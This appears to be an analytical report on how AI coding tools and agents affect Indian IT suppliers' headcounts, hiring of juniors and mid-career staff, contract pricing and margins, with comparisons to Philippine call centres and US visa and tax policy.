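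In India, most of these people work in global capability centres, which are offices owned by the clients. According to the Indian government's Economic Survey for 2024-25, India had more than 1,700 of these centres in FY24, up from about 1,430 in FY19. They employed nearly 1.9 million people, equal to about a third of the workforce of India's whole technology industry. The growth of these centres is consistent with the falling share of Indian software exports that comes from the ten largest listed IT firms.

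A client that opens its own centre may take work from an Indian supplier without any work leaving India. Indian programmers as a group could then do well while suppliers shrink, and suppliers' headcounts alone would make it look as if AI had eliminated jobs that had moved to another employer in Bangalore. The engineers who move probably do better than those who stay, because a centre that works for one company has less need for a large team of beginners. Raymond and Dillon's results on juniors would apply to these centres too, since they belong to the same multinationals.

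### American visas and taxes

American policy changed during the same years, and some of the changes push companies to move programming jobs regardless of AI.

Until 2022, American companies could immediately deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable profit. From that year they had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work done abroad. This raised the short-run cost of all programmers, especially foreign ones, at about the time the hiring slump began. A law of July 2025 restored the immediate deduction only for work done in the United States, so it should bring some work back from abroad.

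US visa rules, by contrast, give companies a reason to hire engineers abroad. Technology companies and Indian suppliers use the H-1B, a temporary work visa, to bring engineers to the United States. In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment for new petitions for workers outside the country. Spread over the visa's initial three years, the payment adds about $33,000 a year to the cost of employing an engineer. A company that wants to hire an engineer who lives in Hyderabad can avoid the payment by employing them there.

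In the same month Senator Bernie Moreno introduced a bill proposing a 25% tax on payments that American companies make to foreign suppliers for services used in the United States. With the tax, the insurer in the earlier example would spend $1.17 million a year on its Indian supplier instead of $936,000, still less than half the $2.4 million the work would cost at home. The tax would matter more in contracts that save the client less, and a client that expects it may delay signing a long contract even if the bill never becomes law.

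The dates help to separate these causes from AI. Revelio Labs' figures end in 2024 and Raymond and Dillon's in June 2025, so the visa payment and the proposed tax can't have affected either. The 2022 tax rule applied to every American company in Raymond and Dillon's study whatever its review date, so it should largely cancel out of their comparison. The effects are harder to separate in Borri and colleagues' study, because the proclamation came ten days before the release of Claude Code 2.0, and companies that depend on foreign engineers may also be the ones that investors expect to gain most from agents. Comparing companies within the same industry reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

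### Call centres in the Philippines

The Philippines offers a comparison because its main offshore work, answering customers' calls and messages, is at least as exposed to AI as programming. The US think tank Brookings has estimated that 86% of a customer service representative's tasks have high potential for automation. Yet the number of jobs grew every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to about two million, according to Philippine industry figures cited in the Fortune article *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026).

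Two million is probably too high for call centres alone. The World Bank counted 1.82 million workers in all Philippine digitally delivered services, 1.6 million of them in contact centres, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). By either count, the industry was large, and generative AI had not shrunk it three years after ChatGPT appeared. But a near-doubling over a decade doesn't show whether growth slowed after 2022.

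Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, attributes the growth to AI lowering the cost of each call, so that companies answer more calls, open more channels and need more people. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised coal consumption. As evidence, Slok cites the fall in unemployment in both India and the Philippines since 2021.

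The unemployment rate is a poor test of the argument. Digital services provide about 3.7% of Philippine jobs, so if a tenth of those jobs vanished and none of the workers found other work, the national rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. Growth in other industries could easily hide that. The headcounts are better evidence. They fit Slok's explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that American companies kept moving calls abroad to save on wages. A Filipino agent earns between about $243 and $1,948 a month, compared with an average of $2,866 in the United States.

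There are signs of such a move on the American side. Listings for customer service representatives in the United States fell from about 150,000 in early 2022 to around 100,000 and have stayed near that level, according to LinkUp. Salesforce said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service jobs because of AI. If Philippine employment grew while American hiring shrank, AI may be making distant workers better substitutes for local ones, as the coordination argument predicts. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that the same thing may be happening in services as on eBay, where automatic translation of listings raised exports by 17.5%.

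The comparison with call centres only partly applies to programming. Tests can often confirm that a program works, but companies can't yet rely on software to detect whether a caller has been helped. Speech and translation tools also help agents in Manila sound more like agents in Ohio, a benefit that doesn't apply to writing code.

Two-thirds of Philippine exporters of digital services told the World Bank that they were implementing AI, but only a quarter had so far seen a change in the kinds of jobs they offer. The Manila Bulletin also reports the bank's warning that if call centres rely more on software, clients may move their business to countries that develop it. A larger share of what clients pay would then leave the Philippines, even if the agents kept their jobs.

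## What has happened to staff at India's IT companies?

Studies of clients' own staff don't count the jobs that suppliers lose when clients use AI, but those losses should appear in Indian suppliers' headcounts. The five largest Indian suppliers, TCS, Infosys, Wipro, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra, employed 1.53 million people in March 2026, about a quarter of India's technology workforce.

### Headcount since the hiring boom

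| Period | Net change in staff at the five firms |
|---|---|
| FY22 | about +273,000 |
| FY23 | about +84,000 |
| FY24 | about −69,000 |
| FY25 | +12,718 |
| FY26 | −7,389 |
| First half of FY27 (April to September 2026) | +16,055 |

The first three figures are the companies' own year-end counts, rounded. The next two come from IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000*, and the last from Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

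In FY24, when AI tools could suggest code but couldn't finish a task alone, the five firms' headcount fell about nine times as much as in FY26. The firms had added more than 350,000 people in the previous two years, so most of the FY24 fall was probably a correction for that hiring. In September 2026 they still employed about 48,000 (3%) fewer people than in March 2023.

TCS alone accounts for the fall in FY26. Its staff shrank by 23,460, according to the headcounts in Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns* (2026), while the other four firms together added about 16,000. Some of that growth came from companies Wipro acquired during the year rather than from hiring.

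| Company | Staff in March 2026 | Change, April to June | Change, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 584,519 | +9,279 | +4,258 |
| Infosys | 328,594 | −532 | +4,480 |
| Wipro | 242,156 | +888 | large fall |
| HCLTech | 227,181 | −3,292 | rise |
| Tech Mahindra | 147,623 | −863 | +1,928 |
| All five | 1,530,073 | +5,480 | +10,575 |

The total implies that Wipro's fall in headcount and HCLTech's rise between July and September almost cancelled out. TCS accounted for 13,537 of the 16,055 staff added in the half-year, or 84%, so most of the recovery was TCS replacing staff it had shed the year before.

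Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that this was not a revival. He expects the five firms to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people over the full year, which he called a record low for the decade. But they added far fewer in FY25 and shrank in FY24 and FY26, so even a gain of 20,000 would be their largest since FY23.

Headcounts also exclude subcontractors. The companies have spent more on subcontractors, partly because tougher American visa rules pushed them to find temporary staff in the United States. TCS's finance chief said the company had also enlarged its bench, the industry's term for staff waiting for a project. Some of the new employees are therefore not yet bringing in revenue.

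### How many people TCS laid off

TCS announced that it would lay off about 12,000 people during FY26, or 2% of its staff. By October 2026, Business Standard was describing a decision to lay off nearly 20,000. The higher figure probably comes from TCS's quarterly headcount, which fell by 19,755 between June and September 2025. Over the full year, headcount fell by 23,460.

The last two numbers measure how much the company shrank, not how many people it dismissed. TCS reported that 13.6% of its IT services staff left in the year to June 2026, roughly 80,000 people at its current size. A company with that many departures can shrink by 20,000 without dismissing anyone if it replaces only three-quarters of them. But a low layoff count can also mislead, because people who resign under pressure are usually counted as ordinary departures.

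The best figure for planned dismissals is therefore 12,000, but the headcounts can't show whether TCS kept to it. Staff numbers did not keep falling after the cuts. TCS added 2,356 people between January and March 2026, and over the next six months it regained 58% of the staff it had lost in FY26. If AI had made whole teams unnecessary, TCS would have had little reason to refill so many jobs so soon, though it may have replaced expensive staff with cheaper ones.

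### Beginners, mid-career staff and specialists

UnearthInsight estimates that new graduates were 60% to 65% of the net new staff at the five firms in the first half of FY27. But TCS, the largest employer, expects to hire about 25,000 new graduates in FY27, compared with 40,000 to 42,000 in earlier years. Infosys is keeping its target at about 20,000. Wipro had hired only 1,000 by October and plans to reach at least last year's 7,500 by March.

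Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, sees the biggest losses among staff with five to twelve years' experience. She told Business Standard that companies are laying off more of them than they replace in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and L1/L2 support. She attributes this to AI reducing the need for routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering roles is growing by about 16% a year, although overall IT hiring has fallen by 3%.

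This differs from the American evidence, in which beginners lose most. The staff pyramid is a likely reason. Suppliers need new contracts to place juniors who move up to senior pay. When clients sign few contracts, more employees paid for ten years' experience end up on work that a fresher with an AI tool can do.

The people who lose these jobs don't automatically qualify for the new ones. Infosys wrote in its FY26 annual report that the emphasis of its work is moving from writing code to orchestration, supervising systems and validating outcomes. A tester who has run manual scripts for ten years knows how to check results, but not necessarily how to direct AI agents or configure a cloud system. Sharma makes the same point about skills, though a staffing company benefits when employers believe the right people are hard to find.

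Advertised pay is diverging in the same way. World Bank (2025), a study of online job adverts in South Asia, finds that jobs requiring AI skills pay about 28% more than comparable white-collar jobs, while those requiring general digital skills pay 12% more. In business services, which include outsourced IT and back-office work, advertised pay fell by 8% relative to other jobs after ChatGPT's release.

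These sources don't include data on what jobs people took after leaving, so they can't show whether India's displaced testers and support staff fared better than the Californian software workers who left the industry after the dot-com crash.

### What managers told ICRIER

Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 651 people at 620 IT firms in ten Indian cities about AI for *AI and Jobs: This Time Is No Different*, a report from the Delhi think tank ICRIER. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and the firms included suppliers, software product companies, call centres, start-ups and client-owned centres.

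About 65% of respondents said that AI had reduced hiring at their organisation, and 24% said AI had increased it. Entry-level staff fared worst, with numbers falling at 55% of firms and rising at 35% over the previous two years. Over the same period, mid-level numbers rose at 42% of firms and fell at 25%, and senior numbers stayed the same at 82% of firms.

These answers may still be consistent with Sharma's account of mid-career losses, because the survey asked about all mid-level staff together. A firm that cuts ten experienced testers and hires fifteen cloud engineers would report an increase. When the survey asked which roles AI was phasing out across the industry, 227 answers mentioned data entry and clerical work, 105 manual testing, 95 entry-level programming and 50 routine infrastructure support.

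Firms in the survey also scored 14 occupations for AI exposure and for changes in demand. Demand had risen most for the more exposed occupations, such as software analysts, application developers and statisticians. Mishra and colleagues interpret this as evidence that AI mainly helps technical staff. But they concede that AI may not have caused the growth, because companies may be applying it to the work for which demand is growing fastest. The same person at each firm scored both exposure and demand, so someone enthusiastic about AI could have scored both too high.

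Their main conclusion is that AI has caused no large-scale job losses. The survey is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because firms were not asked how their total staff had changed. Firms did report on the teams that AI had affected most, and on average those teams had shrunk slightly in almost every department. In 731 of 1,928 cases (38%), the team had shrunk while its output had grown, as one would expect if AI were saving labour.

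The claim that total employment kept growing relies instead on India's official household survey, in which the number of people working in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. That 37% rise in two years is hard to believe, because Nasscom's employment estimate for the whole technology industry in FY25 was only 20% above the official figure for 2021–22, and the five largest firms shrank sharply in 2023–24. The household data also end before companies had AI agents that could complete tasks.

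OpenAI supported the study, and the idea for it came from discussions with OpenAI staff in January 2025. The company benefits if Indian policymakers believe that its products don't destroy jobs. ICRIER says it doesn't accept corporate funding with a mandate outside its own research agenda. Nasscom and large employers such as Infosys and HCLTech advised on the pilot survey, and they have an interest in how the public sees their hiring.

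Managers may play down job losses to avoid criticism, or blame AI for a hiring freeze caused by weak sales, which would look worse to investors. About one in ten of the roughly 6,500 people invited took part in the survey. Each response counts equally, although half the firms have 500 staff or fewer and 14% have more than 10,000, so "65% of firms" can't be converted into a number of jobs. Among the largest firms by revenue, 67% reported less hiring and 18% reported more.

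Among respondents, 44% expected AI to make no major difference to the size of their workforce over the next two years, while 28% expected growth and 27% expected a decline.

### How far Indian firms use AI themselves

Training has not kept up with these changes. Only 4% of the firms in the survey had given AI training to more than half their staff in the previous year, and 89% had trained a quarter or fewer. Firms most often cited a shortage of people with the necessary skills (70%) and the high cost of, and uncertain return on, training (68%).

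TCS reports a much higher figure, saying that more than 270,000 of its employees, about 46%, had "higher-order" AI and machine-learning skills in March 2026. TCS decides which skills count as higher-order, and completing a course doesn't show that someone uses AI in client work. The two figures may still be compatible, since a company with a very large training department would be among the 4%.

South Asia uses AI less than rich countries do but is catching up, according to the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026). Outsourcing is ahead of the region's other industries. By March 2025, employers asked for AI skills in 12% of adverts for business-services jobs, compared with 4% of adverts for other jobs.

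This gap matters because a supplier that adopts AI can keep its contract and do the work with fewer people, while a client that adopts AI first may not need the supplier. Since most clients are in the United States and Europe, Indian staff could lose work to their clients' use of AI before their own employers have changed how they work.

### What job adverts show

The World Bank's first study of job adverts collected by Lightcast, from October 2025, compared occupations across South Asia before and after ChatGPT's release. The great majority of the adverts were Indian. After the release, adverts fell by about 20% in white-collar occupations that are highly exposed to AI and where AI is more likely to replace workers than help them. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, a summary by one of its economists, lists software developers, call-centre agents, accountants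 and proofreaders among these occupations.

The fall was concentrated in entry-level jobs. Entry-level adverts for jobs as exposed as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those for jobs as exposed as an electrician's, while senior adverts showed no such gap. But adverts for jobs that require only secondary schooling also fell by 24%, while those for jobs that require a degree didn't change. Most Indian programmers have degrees, so the fall up to early 2025 may have affected call-centre and clerical staff more than engineers.

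The study compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so adverts for exposed jobs can fall relative to others while still increasing in number. Between 2020 and 2025 adverts in the least exposed occupations roughly quadrupled, and those in the most exposed grew at about half that rate. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with AI. Employers of electricians and machine operators may have started advertising online later than software companies, which would make their adverts grow faster.

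The second study, the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update* (April 2026), tracks individual firms instead of occupations, using about 25 million job adverts posted by 437,300 firms between 2020 and March 2025. It scores each firm's exposure to AI by the kinds of jobs it advertised before ChatGPT's release, then compares a firm at the 25th percentile of exposure with one at the 75th. After the release, the more exposed firm posted 1.5% fewer adverts than it otherwise would have. The reduction was 3.2% for the local offices of foreign multinationals, 1.5% for suppliers with foreign clients and 1.1% for purely local firms.

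The World Bank converts this into 200,000 lost openings, or 1.5% of the 13 million openings in the period. But in a note to the calculation, the Bank says it assumes that AI affected only the most exposed quarter of firms, which posted 11% of the openings. Applying the 1.5% to those firms' openings gives a loss of only about 21,000.

The economists matched 1,824 South Asian suppliers to foreign buyers and scored the buyers' exposure to AI in the same way. Suppliers whose buyers were more exposed cut their job adverts by 10% relative to those whose buyers were less exposed. This relative fall was 12% for suppliers whose own staff did work AI tends to replace, and was not statistically detectable for those whose staff did work AI tends to help.

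Suppliers with highly exposed buyers had not adopted AI any faster than other suppliers. This makes it less likely that they had automated the work themselves, and more likely that their clients were ordering less of it. Of all the evidence on Indian suppliers, this comes closest to showing that clients' use of AI reduces offshore hiring.

Part of the result could be due to weaker demand from a certain kind of foreign client rather than to AI. The study scores buyers by the kinds of jobs they have, not by whether they use AI, and companies with many office workers, such as technology firms, were also cutting their budgets after 2022. The effect was about the same for suppliers of manufactured goods as for suppliers of services, though generative AI should reduce orders for software testing more than orders for car parts.

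### Thirteen companies compared

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock*, which found no effect on hiring from the technology of the mid-2010s, also examines the period after 2022. It covers 13 listed Indian IT firms from FY10 to FY25 and scores each by how exposed its lines of business are to language models. Annual net hiring fell from 8.3% of staff to 3.1% at the more exposed firms but stayed near 7.7% at the less exposed ones, which mainly do engineering research and development.

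That contrast almost disappears in the main statistical test, which controls for permanent differences between firms and for shocks common to all of them in a given year. A firm one standard deviation more exposed slowed its net hiring by only about 0.4 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With only the more reliable headcounts included, the slowdown was about 3.9 points and statistically significant.

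The result is 0.4 or 3.9 depending on the data used. Some of the headcounts in the full sample are estimates, and errors in them could hide a real effect. But with 13 firms, one acquisition or one bad year at a large client can also shift the result. The engineering firms sell to manufacturers' product-development departments, whose budgets may have held up for reasons unrelated to AI.

The study estimates that revenue per employee rose by about 7.5% more for each standard deviation of exposure, but this figure is imprecise too. Its author takes the results as a sign that AI is helping workers, not displacing them, but the results are equally consistent with a moderate loss of jobs that the full sample is too noisy to detect.

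### Overhiring, weak demand and client-owned centres

Overhiring explains the fall in headcount in FY24 better than AI does. The five firms had added 273,000 people in one year to meet pandemic demand, and when that demand faded they had more staff than work. Overhiring is a weaker explanation for FY26, because by then the firms had had three years to shed the surplus.

Weak demand has lasted longer. Vasu puts the industry's revenue growth at 2% to 4% a year and says that headcount still grows roughly in line with revenue. This is evidence against AI as a cause of slower hiring only if suppliers keep the savings from needing fewer people for each contract, which should make revenue grow faster than headcount. If they pass the savings on to clients as lower prices, revenue slows along with hiring.

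Clients may also be spending more on AI and less on outsourced software. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, gives the rising cost of AI and data centres as one reason for weaker hiring in Indian IT, according to Entrepreneur India. A bank that pays more for AI computing has less left for new software, so AI can reduce demand for programmers even before it can do their work.

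Some of the work has moved to other employers in India. Nasscom estimates that the whole technology industry added about 135,000 jobs in FY26. The five firms shrank that year, so other employers, including the client-owned centres, added more than 140,000. The industry's workforce grew 2.3%, more slowly than the average of 3.9% a year between 2015–16 and 2020–21, when automation tools first reached suppliers.

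The centres may not protect Indian programmers for long. They are the local offices of multinationals, and in the World Bank's data they adopted AI the fastest and cut their job adverts the most. Before ChatGPT appeared, they also posted more of the jobs that AI can do than local firms did. This weakens the common assumption that clients keep only their harder work in-house and leave the routine work to suppliers.

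Direct estimates of AI's effect on Indian hiring are too small to explain most of the slump. They are about 1% to 3% of job adverts for a firm's own exposure to AI and about 10% for its clients' exposure, while net hiring at the five largest firms fell from 273,000 people a year to almost none. But the advert data end in March 2025, before coding agents became common at work, and the layoffs at TCS and the mid-career losses that Sharma describes came later.

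## Who keeps the saving when AI shortens the work?

When AI lets a supplier do the same work with fewer people, who keeps the saving depends on the contract. A client that pays by the hour gets a smaller bill at once. Under a fixed price, the supplier keeps the saving until the client can renegotiate, which may take years.

### Discounts, promises and reopened contracts

Clients expected a discount at renewal long before generative AI. The investment bank Nomura estimates that the usual cut was 15% to 25% before AI and that clients' AI-related savings are now 25% to 40%, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). AI therefore seems to have added 10 to 15 percentage points to clients' savings. Nomura sees the largest reductions in application development, maintenance and infrastructure.

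Suppliers describe similar demands. In a Reuters report, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*, Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh (2026) quote the head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian supplier, as saying that clients want the same work for 25% to 30% less. C. Vijayakumar, the chief executive of HCLTech, told investors on an FY26 earnings call that a deal once worth $100 million would now be worth roughly $80 million. Kashish, who writes a newsletter for the Indian brokerage Zerodha, collected his remarks.

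Suppliers also compete by promising future savings. Mohit Joshi, who runs Tech Mahindra, told analysts in July 2026 that some rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years and guaranteeing their prices. If he meant output per person, that is a gain of about 8% to 12% a year. If he meant 70% to 80% fewer hours, hours would have to fall 16% to 28% every year. Joshi was explaining why his company had refused such risks, so he had a reason to make his rivals look reckless.

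Some clients now renegotiate before their contracts are due for renewal. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, gives the example of a contract priced for five engineers when three can now do the job. Clients may ask for a lower price, more work for the same fee or a share of the gains. The research firm Gartner says such renegotiations are becoming more common but not yet widespread. They mostly involve large companies that can measure how much time AI saves.

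Clients can also take the work back and do it themselves with AI. Executives told Reuters that they were losing some work entirely this way, and that contracts were getting shorter, so the next negotiation comes sooner.

### A renewal worked through

Suppose an American retailer pays an Indian supplier $6.0 million a year for a team of 100 to maintain its software. The supplier pays the team $3.5 million, or $35,000 each on average. At renewal the retailer negotiates a 25% lower price. The supplier buys AI tools for $0.2 million a year and cuts the team to 70.

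| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $6.00m | $4.50m | −25% |
| Staff on the contract | 100 | 70 | −30% |
| Wages | $3.50m | $2.45m | −30% |
| AI tools | – | $0.20m | |
| Left for the supplier | $2.50m | $1.85m | −26% |
| Margin | 41.7% | 41.1% | −0.6 points |

The supplier's margin hardly changes, but its profit falls by $650,000 a year. AI saves it $1.05 million in wages and costs $200,000, a net saving of $850,000, while the client's bill falls by $1.5 million. The client therefore gets the whole saving plus some of the supplier's former profit. Any price cut above about 14% would have left the supplier worse off.

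Margin here means what is left after wages and AI tools, so it is higher than the operating margins companies report. If the supplier also spends $1.3 million on offices, sales and training, its operating margin was 20% before the renewal and falls to 12% after it, unless the supplier cuts those costs too.

The example also assumes that the 30 people who leave the team earned the average wage. If they were mostly juniors on $25,000, as they would be if the supplier automated its most junior work, the wage bill would fall by only $750,000 and the margin in the table would drop to 34%.

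The 30 people must also leave the payroll or start other paid work immediately. While they wait for a project, the supplier still pays them, and its margin on the contract is about 18%. A new contract worth about $1.6 million, on the same terms as the renewed one, would restore the lost profit and employ about 25 of them. This is why suppliers talk so much about new work and why a big price cut doesn't always lead to layoffs.

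### Paying for results

Outcome-based pricing changes who benefits first. The table shows what the same supplier would have left under different contracts once AI has reduced its team to 70.

| Contract | Client pays | Left for the supplier | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, at the old rate of $60,000 a person | $4.20m | $1.55m | 37% |
| Results, until the client renegotiates | $6.00m | $3.35m | 56% |
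| Results, after a 25% price cut | $4.50m | $1.85m | 41% |

A supplier paid by the hour loses $950,000 by adopting AI, while one paid for results gains $850,000 until the next negotiation. Outcome-based pricing therefore gives suppliers a good reason to automate quickly, but clients that know this will ask for a price cut in advance.

Reuters, citing people familiar with the terms, described two deals in which clients secure part of the savings from AI. The American supplier Cognizant agreed to split AI-related savings with Daimler Truck. HCLTech will receive nothing from the German utility E.ON for the first year of a cloud management contract, and its later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results, so HCLTech bears the loss if AI saves less than the company expects.

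The pricing change has gone furthest in back-office work. The chief executive of TCS told Reuters that about 80% of its contracts in finance, human resources and other business services now use outcome measures. Malik (2026) reports in *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* that Cognizant signs 45% of its back-office contracts this way. These contracts are still a small part of the industry's revenue, and Infosys has seen no significant increase in them.

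That difference makes sense, because a client can count processed invoices but would have to agree with the supplier on what counts as a finished piece of software. Tech Mahindra wants to get around this problem by selling "service tokens". Each token would be a defined piece of work, such as one step in paying a telecoms company's bills, whether a person or a program does it. AI providers similarly charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text. The client would see the price change as AI does more of the work.

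### How fast prices are falling

Price deflation is the yearly fall in what clients pay for the same amount of IT work. Nomura estimates that AI-led deflation will reduce the revenue of Indian IT services firms by about 3% to 4% in FY27. The estimate covers only this effect, which new work can offset.

A figure this low is consistent with discounts of 25% or more because only some contracts come up for renewal each year. If contracts last five years, a fifth of revenue is renegotiated annually, and an extra discount of 10 to 15 percentage points on that fifth lowers total revenue by 2% to 3%. Shorter contracts and early renegotiations would bring the result closer to Nomura's.

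HCLTech's Vijayakumar estimates that AI puts about 40% of the industry's services at risk, and he expects those services to shrink by 3% to 5% a year for a few years. He put the effect on HCLTech at 2% to 3% of total revenue, which implies that around 60% of its business is in the affected services. A company warning its investors of lost revenue has less reason to exaggerate the loss than an AI vendor would, though forecasting a modest, predictable decline also reassures them.

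Analysts disagree mainly about whether clients will get one large discount or a series of them. Nomura expects pricing pressure to start easing within two or three quarters, because much of the business has already had one round of cuts and TCS, Infosys and Cognizant indicate that deflation has stopped accelerating. The Indian brokerage Systematix also found pricing pressure broadly stable between July and September. But it warns that better models could intensify the pressure, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026).

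Systematix's warning seems more convincing. AI's scores on software tasks rose a lot during 2026, so a client whose discount reflects what the tools could do in 2025 has good reason to ask for another. A stable quarter may only mean that few of these clients have had the chance to ask.

Revenue forecasts have also weakened. In February, the rating agency ICRA's *Navigating a low growth cycle amid GenAI driven uncertainties* (2026) projected dollar revenue growth of 3% to 4% for FY27, after accounting for price cuts and new work. Infosys forecast growth of 1.5% to 3% in July, according to its *AI Revenues at 8.2% in Q1; Resilient Operating Margin of 21.1%* (2026), and lowered this to 1% to 2% in October. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) reports that the bank BNP Paribas expects the sector to grow more slowly than in FY26, excluding acquisitions.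 Weak demand accounts for some of the weakening, so the lower forecasts don't measure AI's effect.

### Why margins held

The large suppliers mostly kept or raised their operating margins between July and September 2026 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*).

| Company | Operating margin | Change from previous quarter | Revenue growth on a year earlier, excluding currency |
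|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 24.0% | none | 2.8% |
| Infosys | 21% | about none | 1.5% |
| HCLTech | 18.2% | +1.3 points | 2.6% |
| Wipro | 16.5% | +0.5 points | 0.6% |
| Tech Mahindra | 14.8% | +0.4 points | 7.2% |

This is what we would expect from the renewal example if suppliers cut costs about as fast as prices. HCLTech attributed part of its improvement to its internal use of AI, and other companies cited automation and more efficient delivery.

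But the exchange rate also helped. Indian suppliers earn mostly in dollars and other foreign currencies and pay most of their staff in rupees, so a weaker rupee raises their margins if nothing else changes. TCS's revenue grew by 11.2% in rupees over the year, compared with 2.8% excluding currency effects. Its margin still fell by 1.2 points from a year earlier, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion*. TCS says it is still investing heavily, which may account for some of that fall.

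The rupee rose sharply in the autumn, which will help show how much the companies had relied on a weak rupee. Kotak, an Indian brokerage, estimates that the rise could cut IT companies' FY27 earnings by 4% to 13% before any currency hedging (webindia123, *Sharp rupee appreciation may cut IT firms' FY27 earnings*, 2026). HSBC analysts expect it to lower margins by 0.75 to 1 percentage point over two quarters (EconoTimes, *Currency Moves May Weigh on Indian IT Margins, HSBC Analysts Say*, 2026).

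Large suppliers have also protected their margins by refusing work. Vijayakumar said that HCLTech had turned down deals that would have added at least $1 billion to its bookings, and Infosys told analysts it had left contracts that no longer made economic sense. Smaller rivals can take some of this business. Between April and June, revenue grew by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized suppliers, while it grew by 1% to 3% at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. So part of the slowdown at the largest firms is a loss of market share, which would not reduce India's exports.

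### The work suppliers hope will replace it

Suppliers hope to be paid for integration, such as connecting a bank's AI agent to its old customer database. AI has a weak record in integration, so this work should last longer than routine coding. Systematix expects future demand to come from integrating AI, managing data and deploying AI at scale, according to webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026). TCS says clients also want systems to control the cost, performance and permissions of their agents.

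Lower costs may also lead clients to order projects they used to postpone. Cognizant says it used AI to rebuild the logistics firm Odyssey's transport-management platform for 37% less than the conventional method would have cost. The project created work for Cognizant if Odyssey would not have paid the full price, but otherwise it cut Cognizant's revenue from the job by more than a third. Publicity about such projects rarely makes clear whether the client would have paid the full price.

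Another possible source is the client's own offices, as Nomura expects some large companies to sell their global capability centres to IT services firms over the next one to two years. Such a sale would raise the buyer's revenue and headcount without creating any jobs in India.

TCS reported AI revenue at an annual rate of $3.1 billion for July to September, just over 10% of its sales. Infosys's share was 10.5%, up from 8.2% a quarter earlier (Gandharv (2026), in *Infosys Q2 Earnings*). HCLTech reported $219 million for the quarter from what it calls "advanced AI", 78% more than a year earlier. Nomura thinks AI could provide 15% to 20% of the industry's business by the end of FY28, compared with about 10% now.

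These figures are not comparable, because each company decides what counts as AI revenue. HCLTech includes work on data centres and chips among the services that make AI possible, and Wipro has a contract to run and improve a technology company's AI models. Tech Mahindra has renamed its application development and maintenance "agentic development and modernization services", though its chief operating officer insisted this was more than a change of name. A company could reasonably include or exclude revenue from an old maintenance contract on which engineers now use AI.

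Much of TCS's AI revenue appears not to add to its total revenue. Its annualized AI revenue rose from $2.6 billion in April to June, according to TCS (2026), to $3.1 billion in the next quarter, which is an increase of about $125 million in quarterly terms. Total quarterly revenue rose by only $18 million, from $7.624 billion to $7.642 billion (EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026) gives the later figure). TCS's non-AI revenue must therefore have fallen by about $107 million, or 1.5%, in three months. By the same calculation, Infosys's non-AI revenue fell by about 2%.

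If these falls continued for a year, they would be considerably faster than Nomura's 3% to 4%. Clients are probably moving their budgets to AI projects, and the companies are probably also relabelling existing work as AI work, but the totals can't be used to tell how much each contributes.

### Clients, shareholders, staff and AI providers

Clients gain most on existing work. Infosys's finance chief, Jayesh Sanghrajka, said that competition was rising and productivity gains would "get passed back to the client largely". He also said that AI projects earned better prices and that most of the company's growth that year had come from pricing, because volumes were weak. The difference may be because clients can compare several bids to maintain an old system but have little idea what a new AI project should cost. The higher prices may not last once more suppliers have done similar projects.

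Shareholders have kept their current profits but lost much of the value of their shares. TCS's net profit rose 7.6% over the year in rupees, less than the roughly 8% that the weaker currency added to its revenue. Its shares fell 35.7% between the start of 2026 and 8 October, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). Investors evidently expect lower profits than they did a year ago, though share prices also depend on interest rates, the exchange rate and general fear of AI.

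There is little sign that the remaining staff are getting the saving. In the example, the client pays 7% more per person after the renewal, but average wages stay the same. Even at Coforge, where fast growth should put employees in a strong position, spending on staff rose about 20% in FY26 while revenue rose about 30%. Vijayakumar said HCLTech could not readily redeploy everyone whose work AI had reduced, because automation was also doing some of the entry-level work they might have moved to.

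The AI providers' share is the hardest to estimate, because TCS and Infosys advertise their AI revenue but not what they pay for models. In the example, the providers get $0.2 million, or 19 cents for each dollar of wages saved. If the AI bill doubled during a contract with a guaranteed price, the supplier's margin would fall from 41% to 37%. Joshi warned of this risk when he criticised rivals for fixing prices while chip costs were rising. Systematix expects the price of each token to fall, but agents that do more of the work also use more tokens, so the total bill could rise.

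## Can past cycles forecast what AI will do to programmers?

Clients now keep most of the money AI saves on existing software work. If they don't spend that money on more software, suppliers need fewer people. If they spend it on software that used to be too expensive, the extra work could employ as many programmers as before, or more. Extra orders probably explain why HfS Research's forecast of Indian job losses failed in the 2010s. A forecast based on those years assumes demand will respond as strongly this time.

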